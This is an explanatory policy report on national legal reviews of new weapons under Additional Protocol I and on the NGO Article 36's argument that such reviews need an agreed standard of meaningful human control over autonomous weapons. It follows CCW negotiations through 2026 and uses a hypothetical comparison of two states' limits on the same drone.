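# Article 36's critique of national weapons reviews as a safeguard for autonomous weapons

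## What a national weapons review is

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Governments disagree about whether these weapons need their own treaty. Some say existing law is enough, partly because most states already have a duty to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision that creates this duty, argues that the checks are useful but not enough on their own.

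A weapons review is a state's own legal assessment of a new weapon or a new way of fighting. The duty to conduct one comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 36 of the Protocol is called "the review provision" in this report to distinguish it from the organisation of the same name. The Protocol is part of international humanitarian law, the law on how the parties to an armed conflict may fight.

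In the 1970s, diplomats were discussing bans on particular weapons and particular kinds of injury. Justin McClelland (2003) recounts in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* that such bans were unlikely to achieve much if nobody kept track of what weapons were being developed. The provision therefore has each state monitor its own weapons development against its own legal obligations.

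### What the provision requires

The review provision applies whenever a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon that is new to it, or a new "means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other rule of international law that applies to that state, would prohibit using the weapon, means or method "in some or all circumstances".

Two publications of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with the law of armed conflict, help lawyers interpret that sentence. *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (Pictet, Pilloud and colleagues, 1987) explains the Protocol from its text and drafting history. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) is a practical handbook. Neither binds governments. The ICRC's *Review of new weapons* describes the guide as combining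 the ICRC's own interpretation with the practice of states that had review procedures, and only six states had made their procedures available when the guide came out.

The words "means" and "method" extend the duty well beyond guns and bombs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) counts any equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability as a means of warfare, even if it is not a weapon. A method is a way of using weapons, such as high-altitude bombing or sending drones in swarms. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

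According to the 1987 commentary, which Lawand and colleagues quote, a reviewer has to consider only a weapon's "normal or expected use". States need not foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

### A review, step by step

Lawand and colleagues recommend that the authority studying, developing or buying a weapon submit it for review at each stage, and in any case before the state signs a production or purchase contract. Norway's rules put the first review in the concept phase, while a 1974 US Defense Department instruction set the deadline at the award of the first production contract. The Norwegian and Swedish reviewers could also open a case on their own initiative, which is useful because a review body without that power depends on procurement officials to tell it about new weapons.

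A state that buys a weapon abroad must do its own review and cannot rely on the legal opinion of the seller or another government. A weapon counts as new if the state is acquiring it for the first time, even if it is not new in a technical sense. An old weapon needs a new review if a modification alters its function or if the state has joined a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality.

For software, it is harder to say how much change triggers another review. Buchan proposes a test of "material change". Under this test, making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a new review, but modifying defensive cyber software to pursue the enemy on the enemy's own networks would. Australia's defence department goes further for autonomous weapons and wants reviews to continue throughout a system's life, including its time in service.

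The provision lets each state decide who conducts the reviews. At the time of the guide, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used standing committees, while Australia and the United States gave the task to a senior military lawyer who consulted experts. In Britain, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews*, serving military lawyers conduct the reviews on behalf of the ministry's legal services. Most of these arrangements are within defence ministries. Sweden was a partial exception, as its government appointed the members of the review body, who included a foreign ministry lawyer and people from the Surgeon-General's office.

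The reviewers then need evidence. Lawand and colleagues list the following kinds:

- a full technical description, including the targets the designers have in mind;
- performance data, such as the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, its failure rates, the area the weapon covers, and whether its users can limit its effects in time and space;
- medical data on the wounds it causes and the likely death rate;
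- studies of damage to the natural environment.

They add that reviewers should be able to demand more information and order tests. US Army rules, for instance, required the developer to run experiments, including wound ballistics studies, at the Judge Advocate General's request. The list dates from 2006, and much of it concerns a weapon's physical effects on people. For an autonomous weapon, the entry on the targeting mechanism matters most.

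Once they have the evidence, the reviewers apply the law in a set order. They first check whether the weapon is specifically banned, either by a treaty the state has joined or by customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. This step rules out poison, chemical and biological weapons, and lasers designed to blind permanently.

If no specific ban applies, the reviewers turn to the general rules that cover all weapons. A weapon must not by its nature cause unnecessary suffering to combatants. It must not be indiscriminate, meaning its users must be able to direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires. A state also may not use weapons that it intends or expects to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Because the provision covers "any other rule" that applies to the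 state, the review can also consider human rights law and environmental law.

Some general rules are hard to apply in advance. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and a commander normally judges that case by case, for a particular target. A reviewer has no particular target to consider, but Lawand and colleagues write that the reviewer can ask whether troops could use the weapon lawfully in foreseeable situations and under certain conditions. For example, a weapon with a very wide blast radius may be difficult to use lawfully against a target in a crowded town.

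Lawyers also dispute whether the last step of a review should be to apply the Protocol's "Martens clause", which places people whom no treaty rule protects under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawand and colleagues want reviewers to test a weapon against those standards when no other rule covers it. Buchan disagrees. On his reading of state practice, the clause helps lawyers interpret other rules and sets no separate test. The dispute matters for autonomous weapons because a separate duty to respect public conscience could rule out machines that target people, even if they were accurate.

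A review can end in approval or refusal, but the phrase "in some or all circumstances" also allows results in between. Reviewers may ask for design changes, or they may approve a weapon on conditions that the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that picks its own targets. In tests it tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does far worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the conditions in which it works, instead of rejecting it. Conditional approval is probably the most useful thing a review can offer for autonomous weapons, though it depends on commanders following the checklist.

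Lawand and colleagues argue that a finding of illegality should halt a project as a matter of law. Yet the Swedish ordinance they cite had the review body "urge" the project's sponsor to change the design, look at alternatives or limit the weapon's use. Both Sweden and the United States also allowed a higher authority to reconsider the reviewers' decision.

### What the provision leaves open

The review provision does not prescribe a procedure. The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* (2021) holds that each party must at least have a permanent procedure that is mandatory for all arms development and procurement. Buchan thinks a state may instead set up a committee for a particular review or assign it to a single official, as long as the reviewer has the necessary expertise. He thinks even a battlefield commander could conduct the review with a legal adviser's help, but doubts that a commander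 would have the expertise to review AI.

A state does not have to publish the findings of its weapons reviews or show them to other governments. Lawand and colleagues derive a narrower duty from another article of the Protocol, under which parties share the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it. Other parties may therefore ask how a state reviews its weapons, but they have no right to see its conclusions about any particular weapon. Some states' freedom of information laws cover review decisions, with exceptions for national security.

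The provision creates no international body to receive, compare or overrule reviews. Two states could examine the same weapon, reach opposite conclusions, and both have met their obligation.

### Which states have the duty

The provision binds the more than 170 states party to the Protocol as treaty law, although Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties, but both review new weapons. The American programme dates from 1974, three years before the Protocol. The United States conducts its reviews as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that the provision reflects customary law. Israel praises reviews as the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not describe them as a customary duty.

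A government can change its own policy when it likes, but customary law might oblige states outside the Protocol to conduct reviews. Supporters of this view can point to the large number of parties and, Buchan suggests, to an earlier review obligation in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles. That precedent looks weak because the parties only reserved the right to reach a further understanding as weapons improved, which is closer to a promise of future negotiations than to a national legal check. Buchan sees larger problems in the practice of states. Many parties probably do not comply, and the only evidence from non-parties, whose practice ought to count heavily here, comes from two states that treat reviews as optional.

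The other candidate is Common Article 1, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions and obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. The ICRC holds that a duty to review weapons follows from it. Buchan agrees, since a state can hardly ensure respect for the law while it fields weapons it has never checked, but he thinks this duty is smaller than the one in the Protocol. States would have to check a weapon only against humanitarian law, and only before it reaches the battlefield rather than from the study stage onwards. This seems the stronger argument, but it would still allow states outside the Protocol to develop a weapon for years before reviewing it.

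### Autonomous weapons, Article 36 and the CCW

Official UN papers usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Some weapons already in service have considerable autonomy. Buchan cites Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system, which identifies incoming projectiles, predicts whether they will hit populated areas and makes the final decision to intercept them. He contrasts such weapons with decision-support systems like Israel's Gospel, which suggests buildings to bomb but leaves the decision to intelligence officers.

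Article 36 describes itself as a specialist non-profit organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons. Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes founded it in 2011, according to UIA's yearbook entry *Article 36*. Its name refers to the treaty's requirement that states review new weapons, according to its profile on the recruitment site CharityJob. Rappert, Moyes and colleagues (2012), including Nash, contrasted the narrow reviews that states conduct with civil society's broader role in setting standards for weapons, and argued that the reviews deserve campaigners' attention in their own right. Article 36 was a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Moyes coordinated the coalition until 2024. Article 36 also introduced the idea of "meaningful human control" into the debate. It is an advocacy group whose past funders include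 the Austrian and Irish governments, which both want a binding treaty, but it also lists a British government arms control centre among its funders and states that its work is independent of them.

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty framework with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2001 its members urged every state that did not yet review new weapons to start. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Russia contended that existing humanitarian law already governs the technology,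 and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the drafters of the existing law did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

The compromise gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (decision quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The parties will decide only afterwards whether the instrument will be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. For now, no treaty rule deals specifically with autonomy, so anyone reviewing an autonomous weapon must apply the general rules.

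## The case for relying on reviews instead of a new treaty

Some governments think the general rules are adequate for that job. At a CCW meeting of experts in 2015, the United Kingdom described weapons review as a process "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". Article 36 quoted the line a year later in a briefing for CCW delegates to reject it. Israel also regards reviews as the best safeguard against unlawful weapons.

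Russia made a broader case in September 2026, when it told the committee preparing the Review Conference that international law is "fully applicable" to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further bans or restrictions. Russia agreed that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. The automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, also records that the United States wanted the CCW's expert group to work out in more detail how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons. The United States also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they carry out their obligations.

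### Why reviews might work better than a treaty

The simplest argument for relying on reviews is that existing law already covers every weapon. If troops cannot direct an autonomous weapon at a military target, using it is already illegal, and an honest reviewer has to reject it or restrict it to situations where they can. Richard Moyes pointed out in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) that no state had ever argued in the CCW that the law does not apply. The disagreement is about whether the general rules are specific enough for a reviewer to reach a decision. Article 36 thinks they are not, because they set no standard of human control.

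The CCW's own history is also awkward for this argument, because states have repeatedly written special rules for weapons that the general law already covered. The United States cited some of these rules in September 2026, when it objected to a sentence stating that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the expert group's session on 3 September, the American delegate said that some rules do depend on the technology, and gave the CCW's rules on mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons as examples. The American point is correct, though Russia wanted to keep the phrase.

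A better argument is that a reviewer has a real weapon to examine, with test results and a planned use, while treaty drafters have to define a technology that is still changing. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) found this hard. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December of that year, describes such a system as one or more weapons integrated with technology that lets them find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". Nine months later, delegations were still asking what it meant for people to choose a "specific group of targets" themselves. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, the chair had to explain on record that a particular formation identified by personnel is such a group, but a class of targets is not if the weapon decides which members to engage. A weapon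 given only the class therefore still counts as autonomous.

A reviewer doesn't need a definition of autonomous weapons, since the review provision applies to any new weapon, autonomous or not. But this argument is weaker than it was in 2015, because the expert group agreed on a definition in September 2026. The decision was by consensus among 128 countries, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, which said a definition had "long eluded us", praised the result as flexible and clear.

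General rules can also make a reviewer's work harder. In the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, Rain Liivoja, a law professor who has served on academic and government delegations to the expert group, contrasts autonomous weapons with anti-personnel mines. The Ottawa Convention, which bans these mines, defines them concisely, so even basic legal advice at the time of purchase may be enough to identify one. Reviewing an autonomous weapon requires a close study of its capabilities and uses, followed by detailed legal analysis. Liivoja expects new rules on autonomy to be difficult to apply too, so a treaty would not necessarily make these reviews as easy as those of mines.

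Supporters of reviews can also argue that the duty to review weapons already exists, while a new treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the governments most opposed would probably stay out. This argument is fair for the roughly 170 parties to the Protocol, but weaker for the United States and Turkey, which are outside it. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and Turkey told the expert group in September 2026 that it could not accept language taken from the review provision.

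The most persuasive argument today is that a state can improve its reviews without waiting for its rivals to agree. Liivoja reports that Estonia and Finland formalised their procedures while the CCW talks went on, that France issued instructions to guide its reviews, and that Britain and Australia convened expert meetings. None of these steps required Russia's consent. Article 36 objected in 2016 that improving reviews as an interim measure would take a lot of time and effort and divert resources from reaching an international agreement. That objection was stronger when an agreement looked closer. After ten more years without a treaty, it seems unlikely that work on reviews held the negotiations back.

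### Substitute or first step

Not everyone who promotes reviews opposes a treaty. For its 2016 briefing, Article 36 examined the statements states made at two CCW meetings in 2015. Some states described wider use of reviews as a necessary step, particularly while there was no international agreement. Several wanted states to share their procedures and develop common standards from them, and there were also proposals to build the technical expertise needed to review autonomous weapons. A government could support all of these proposals and still want a treaty. Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States also briefly outlined how they conduct reviews.

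Treaty supporters were still suspicious, with some reason. Liivoja recalls in the Lieber Institute post that the states that talked most about reviews early in the expert group's work were "dead set against" any legally binding measures. Praise for reviews therefore sounded like a claim that nothing else was needed.

Liivoja considers the choice between reviews and new law a false one. A reviewer applies whatever law binds the state, which would include a future treaty on autonomous weapons. If states agreed on how much human control a weapon must allow, someone would still have to check each weapon against that rule, and without effective national reviews the rule would achieve very little. This is a strong reason to improve reviews, but it doesn't support using them in place of a treaty, because it depends on reviewers having new rules to apply.

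Argentina and Australia have each submitted detailed working papers on reviews to the expert group, as have the Netherlands and Switzerland jointly. Switzerland clearly sees reviews as a complement to a treaty, since it told the preparatory committee in September 2026 that its objective remained a legally binding instrument, possibly combined with political commitments. Australia's position is less clear. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session on 3 September, it backed a draft that contained prohibitions as well as reviews, but the draft was not binding and left open the form of any later instrument.

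### Guiding Principle (e) and the 2023 paragraph

Despite the suspicion, states found it easier to agree on wording about reviews than on most other subjects. The expert group concluded by consensus that national reviews are "a useful tool" for assessing whether the law prohibits an autonomous weapon. Principle (e) of the group's Guiding Principles, which the CCW's members endorsed in 2019, repeats the review provision almost word for word.

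The drafters' one important addition was the opening phrase "In accordance with States' obligations under international law", which allowed states outside the Protocol to accept the principle. The drafters left out any mention of autonomous weapons. Liivoja attributes the omission partly to convenience and partly to a worry that naming such weapons would acknowledge that they exist or make their use seem legitimate.

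In the 2019 commentary, Article 36 called Principle (e) a "straightforward reassertion" of a treaty obligation that "does not add anything of value". Moyes also noted that the principle's opening words tie the duty to the treaty, and so avoid suggesting that the whole duty is customary law binding on all states. The criticism seems right as far as the law goes, because the principle created no new duty for either parties or non-parties to the Protocol.

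Moyes saw more promise in Principle (g), which asks states to assess and reduce the risks of any weapon system at every stage from design to deployment. Its wording is not tied to the Protocol, so it applies to every CCW state. Moyes presumed such an assessment would include checking whether a weapon is lawful, and thought it could also cover unpredictable behaviour and the cumulative harm from using a type of weapon over time. States had probably not meant to promise that much, and Moyes described the formulation as comparatively casual.

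In 2023 the expert group agreed on what a review of an autonomous weapon should examine. Reviewers must "seek to assess" whether the weapon can be used in conformity with international law, and should consider its technical performance, its intended use, and the tasks and types of target it might be given. The group added that exchanging best practices "could enhance" reviews. Liivoja points out in a Lieber Institute post that the 2023 paragraph, unlike Principle (e), deals specifically with autonomous weapons and with the quality of the review.

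The list is sensible, but it sets no standard that a weapon must meet on any item. The main question, read literally, is also easier to satisfy than the one in the review provision. A weapon that troops could use lawfully only in an empty desert is "capable" of lawful use, but under the provision the reviewer would also have to determine that the law prohibits using it in a town.

### Reviews in the 2025–2026 draft

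The GGE on LAWS next had to write elements of a possible instrument. Under its December 2025 draft, states "should" review autonomous weapons when studying, developing, acquiring or adopting them, using the same test as the review provision. The draft encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A separate paragraph calls for a further review when a modification has "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. This resembles Buchan's test of material change, but it names the functions that matter in an autonomous weapon.

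For parties to the Protocol, "should" was weaker than their existing duty to review weapons. The draft addressed this by presenting all the measures as things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the group to delete those words, arguing that the measures should themselves become legal rules, and reminded delegates that the Protocol already required reviews.

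By September the chair had changed the wording. States "must" now conduct reviews, but in accordance with their obligations under applicable international law. The debate on 3 September, in the United Nations transcript, shows how far the sides had moved since 2015:

- The United States wanted to remove "must" and said it could not accept the sub-paragraph on modified weapons.
- Turkey asked the group to delete the phrase taken from the review provision and to require reviews only "as appropriate".
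- Russia called one sub-paragraph redundant and proposed deleting it in full, though the automatic transcript does not preserve which one.
- Panama, which wants a binding treaty, defended "must".
- Brazil, which wants one too, called the paragraph "absolutely central" and suggested returning to an earlier American proposal on modified weapons as a way out.

Britain made the more technical objection that the test in the draft was whether a modification complied with humanitarian law, when it should be whether the modified weapon can still be used in compliance with that law. New targeting software, for example, cannot be judged lawful or unlawful without considering what the weapon will do with it.

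So the governments that most want a treaty were defending reviews, while some of those that oppose one were trying to limit what the text required of them. Turkey stated the next day that it would review weapons according to its own obligations only, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Russia's statement to the preparatory committee relied on existing law and national discretion, and did not mention reviews. The United States still wanted states to share their practice, but did not present reviews as the alternative to a treaty. A few statements from one month cannot prove that these governments have dropped the argument for relying on reviews, but they suggest that opposition to a treaty no longer depends on it.

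The report the group adopted that week retained reviews but not the requirement to review modified weapons. France listed that requirement among the missing elements when the preparatory committee met, and the United States confirmed that the group had not reached consensus on when and how states should review modifications. This limits the argument that reviews can advance without agreement among rivals. A state can improve its own procedure alone, but common standards for reviews are subject to the same consensus rule as a treaty.

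### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's report went to the Review Conference, where Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. According to Løvold, the attempt to open negotiations failed because Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the new mandate is only to "elaborate" an instrument.

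In 2026, states also put off deciding whether that instrument will be binding. JURIST reports that the expert group will make a recommendation on this after the drafting. States had put off the same decision in 2023, when they asked the group for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate reproduced in the United Nations (2025) report on the 2025 CCW meeting.

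Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International told the Associated Press that it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). In the meantime, states have roughly the arrangement Britain recommended in 2015, in which each applies existing law through its own reviews. France and the United States want the expert group to do more work on modified weapons, so the group may return to the subject in 2027.

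## Article 36's argument that reviews need an agreed rule to apply

Article 36 replied to Britain's case for reviews within the year. *An urgent priority for humanity* (2015) contains two statements that Thomas Nash made to the CCW that November, and Elizabeth Minor developed them in the briefing paper that Article 36 gave delegates in April 2016. They objected that reviewers of autonomous weapons have no agreed rule on the most important question, how much control a person must keep over an attack. Neither Nash nor Minor opposed weapons reviews, and Nash wanted states to strengthen them, for instance by reassessing weapons in light of the harm they cause in use.

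### The argument step by step

The argument's premise is that a reviewer applies the law that already binds the state and has no authority to add to it. A bold reviewer could read the general rules broadly, but Minor noted that reviewers seem to have preferred narrow, conservative readings in the past.

Article 36 next argues that existing law does not specify how much human control an attack needs. Its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper for the CCW's expert group, mentions an opposing Dutch argument that human control, as a standard, already follows from existing law and practice, so states need not write it down separately. Article 36 replied that states should make the standard explicit even if it is implicit now, because autonomy blurs the legal terms behind it.

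The main example is the word "attack". Commanders have to make many of their legal judgements separately for each attack. If a state treats one activation of a weapon as one attack, however long the weapon operates and however many targets it hits, the commander makes those judgements only once.

If both steps hold, reviewers have "no shared basis" for judging human control, as Nash put it.

Article 36 proposes "meaningful human control" over individual attacks as the standard. It treats "meaningful" as a placeholder and would accept "sufficient" or "necessary" instead. It does not demand absolute control, since soldiers are never certain what a weapon will do. In 2015, some governments complained that the idea was vague. Nash replied that several of them had promised to keep their weapons under human control, so they should be able to explain how. Their explanations, he said, would help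 identify the limits.

### Two reviews of one drone

In a hypothetical example of the problem, two states buy the same drone, which searches for armoured vehicles by their shape and heat and attacks any it finds without human approval. Both states conduct a full review with the same test data. State A approves the drone for flights of up to 10 minutes over at most 1 square kilometre, while State B approves it for 12 hours over 400 square kilometres.

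State B's commander may therefore keep the drone active across an area 400 times as large and for 72 times as long. A car at 60 kilometres an hour can cross State B's square in 20 minutes, so the traffic may change completely many times before the drone lands.

Both states have met their obligation under the review provision, and there is no agreed rule on control for determining which limit is wrong. Exchanging review procedures might not reveal the difference, because the procedures could be identical. Minor observed that states calling for more openness in 2015 mostly meant openness about review procedures, not results. If State A learned of State B's limits, State A's armed forces would have a reason to ask for looser limits of their own.

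### Further objections

In 2016, Article 36 added several objections that do not depend on the lack of an agreed rule. Only a state that wants an autonomous weapon will review it, although the effects of such weapons may reach well beyond the states that use them. Other governments have no formal way to comment or object. This is true of every national decision about weapons, so this objection holds only if autonomous weapons would change warfare for everyone, as Article 36 believes.

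Reviews also tend to examine one weapon at a time, while Article 36 is concerned about a general shift of control from people to machines. A reviewer might approve a drone that flies for 10 minutes, then a version that flies for 20, without ever having to consider what further increases would lead to. Early approvals could become precedents for approving later weapons that a state would have refused if it had considered the whole development first. This seems plausible, though Minor gave no example of it happening.

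Timing is another concern. If lawyers see a weapon only after the government has decided to research or buy it, they are checking a policy that has already been chosen. Minor thought relying on reviews therefore treats the development of autonomous weapons as inevitable. But this criticism applies mainly to poor reviews, since the ICRC advises states in its guide to begin at the study stage.

Minor also argued that small teams, mostly of lawyers, should not settle ethical and political questions about the future of war. These teams may lack the technical knowledge to assess a complex system, and they do not answer to the public as governments do. States created the CCW partly because the Protocol's general provisions were so broad that they wanted a forum for banning particular weapons. Returning these questions to national reviewers would, on this view, defeat the CCW's purpose.

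Some of these faults can be fixed. Article 36 and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic compared weapons reviews with the regulation of medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and police weapons. In their early findings, they favoured several phases of analysis, an automatic new review when evidence of harm appears, independent bodies to enforce compliance, and clear political responsibility for the result. Such reforms would help with timing and expertise, but they would not settle how much control State A and State B should require.

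Article 36 warned in 2015 that governments promoting reviews as the main response to autonomous weapons might make a treaty harder to achieve. It saw no evidence that reviews had ever stopped a particular weapon. Secrecy and the small number of states that conduct reviews limit what is known about their record.

### Reviews as a way to apply a treaty

By November 2017, Article 36 saw a larger role for reviews. Its discussion paper proposed a treaty that would require meaningful human control and prohibit the use of weapons without it. States would apply the treaty through their weapons reviews, following agreed guidance on what to examine. Article 36's *Evaluating ‘meaningful human control’ in weapon review processes* (2017), a short summary of the proposal, calls reviews "one implementation mechanism" and repeats that they are not sufficient alone.

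The guidance has four areas, and State A and State B would have to consider each of them.

The first is whether the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, including how it sorts objects into targets and non-targets. Both states have the same drone and test results. But State B's drone flies from afternoon into night, so it meets more changes of light, temperature and weather than one that flies for 10 minutes, and State B needs evidence that the sensors work in all those conditions.

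The second area is the information available to the commander. Reviewers would examine the target profile, the sensor data that the drone takes to indicate an armoured vehicle, and ask what else might match it, such as a tractor with a hot engine. They would also ask whether the commander can understand the place where the drone will use force. State A's commander could survey a whole square kilometre shortly before launch, while State B's commander would have to predict 12 hours of movement across 400 square kilometres.

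Under the third area, timely judgement and intervention, reviewers look at how long the drone operates, how many times it can strike, what it reports back, and whether the commander can stop it or change its instructions. A live video link and a dependable way to recall the drone could improve State B's case somewhat by making a long flight easier to justify, at least until the enemy jammed the link.

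The fourth is the accountability of commanders and of the people responsible for the drone's technical performance. A 12-hour flight may outlast the shift of the officer who launched the drone, so State B would need to decide in advance who is responsible for a strike after that shift ends.

These questions make State B's permission look difficult to justify, but the guidance would not set a maximum area or flight time. Article 36 admitted that it drew no "clear lines" between sufficient and insufficient control. The tests also affect one another, because a broad target profile might require a smaller area and a shorter flight. State B could reply that its profile is narrow enough to permit a large area, and State A might disagree. Article 36 wanted this flexibility because nobody can foresee every future weapon. As a result, the 2017 proposal would only partly fix the inconsistency that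 Article 36 had criticised in 2015. It would make State B give reasons and establish that too little control is unlawful, but the two states could still set different limits.

The paper also addressed a way to avoid reviews. An armed drone may pass its review as a weapon controlled by a person, and its owner may later connect it to a separate computer that chooses the targets. Article 36 wanted reviewers to examine the drone and the computer together as a new system, even if neither component was new.

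Article 36's later policy included firmer rules. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2022), in *CCW Review Conference Special Part III*, an episode of the organisation's podcast, described a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can effectively control, and require meaningful human control over the rest. A ban on targeting people is easier for a reviewer to apply than a general duty of control, because it doesn't depend on the size of the area. But it would not settle the example, because the drone targets vehicles. Moyes preferred to negotiate the treaty outside the CCW, without waiting for Russia or the United States, hoping it would influence states that refused to join.

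### Do the general rules already limit State B?

A defender of existing law could say that the example leaves out most of the law. Even without a rule on human control, State B must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, explains how strict these rules can be. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC therefore concludes that the commander must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole time the weapon is active, allowing for changes the commander can reasonably foresee. For example, the ICRC regards sending a weapon after troop carriers as an indiscriminate attack if civilian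 vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

On this reading, State B's reviewer could not approve 12-hour flights over farmland if the drone confuses tractors with armoured vehicles. The rule on precautions might also require State B to choose another available weapon if it would reduce the danger to civilians by letting a person step in before the strike. Article 36's argument is therefore too strong if it means that existing law has no bearing on State B's limits.

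But not all states read the law as the ICRC does. Australia, Britain, France and several others hold that military advantage should be assessed for the attack "as a whole", and the US military's legal manual takes a similar view. The ICRC accepts this when strikes are connected, as when several weapons destroy the radars of one air defence system, but insists that an attack must be a finite event. State B might call its 12-hour flight a single attack and weigh the civilian harm from one strike against the military advantage of all of them. The ICRC would object unless the strikes were connected. The disagreement is about what counts as one attack, and Article 36 expected autonomy to stretch the meaning of that term.

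Location also matters. The general rules probably forbid State B's flight over a busy town. They may allow both flights over an empty desert, where anyone who still objects to State B's is relying on moral concerns such as human dignity, as Nash openly did. The missing rule matters most in places between these extremes, such as thinly populated country with a few roads. The reviewer then has to decide how much uncertainty about passing vehicles a commander may accept, and the general rules give no standard for deciding.

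### Liivoja's objection

In the Lieber Institute post, Liivoja argues that the choice between reviews and new law is a false one. This does little to weaken Article 36's argument, because Article 36 had proposed combining the two more than six years earlier. Liivoja also grants that the early sceptics had good reasons, including that each state's own legal interpretations unavoidably affect its reviews.

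The point counts against Minor's 2016 advice to put a treaty before better reviews, because State B would need time to train people to test the drone's target profile.

### The ICRC's position

The ICRC comes close to Article 36's conclusion but has more confidence in existing law. It calls reviews a "critical tool" and expects a rigorous review to already impose many of the limits it wants. In such a review, the reviewer must be able to understand and predict how the weapon will work, and must review it again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. The ICRC still thinks reviews cannot replace international limits, because states disagree about what the existing rules require and those rules do not answer every humanitarian and ethical question.

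The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, as well as those that target people. For the others it proposes limits on:

- targets, which would have to be military by nature, such as tanks or radars;
- the duration, area and number of strikes;
- the situations of use, which would exclude places where civilians or civilian objects are present;
- human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off where feasible.

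Under these rules, State B could still use the drone to hunt tanks outside inhabited areas, but not to attack a civilian bus carrying troops. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses such a bus to explain this limit, because the bus may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. In that August paper, the ICRC called the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but asked for the ban on targeting people and the limit to military objects so that the text would do more than restate existing law.

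Liivoja thinks the ICRC's campaign for new rules has overshadowed its role as guardian of the existing law. The criticism has some merit, because states that hear mostly about gaps in the law may neglect the duties they already have. But most of the ICRC's position paper is about those duties, and it explains more carefully than Article 36 does why reviews are insufficient. Its argument depends only on states disagreeing about the result of applying existing law, not on that law leaving human control unregulated.

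### How different states might read a treaty

A broadly worded treaty would not remove that disagreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) notes that the expert group's September report affirms the need for human control and judgement but omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply control in practice, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

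For example, before the group adopted its report, Turkey put on record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Turkey also did not read them as requiring constant direct control. If a treaty used only those words, State A could cite them to justify its 10 minutes and State B to justify its 12 hours.

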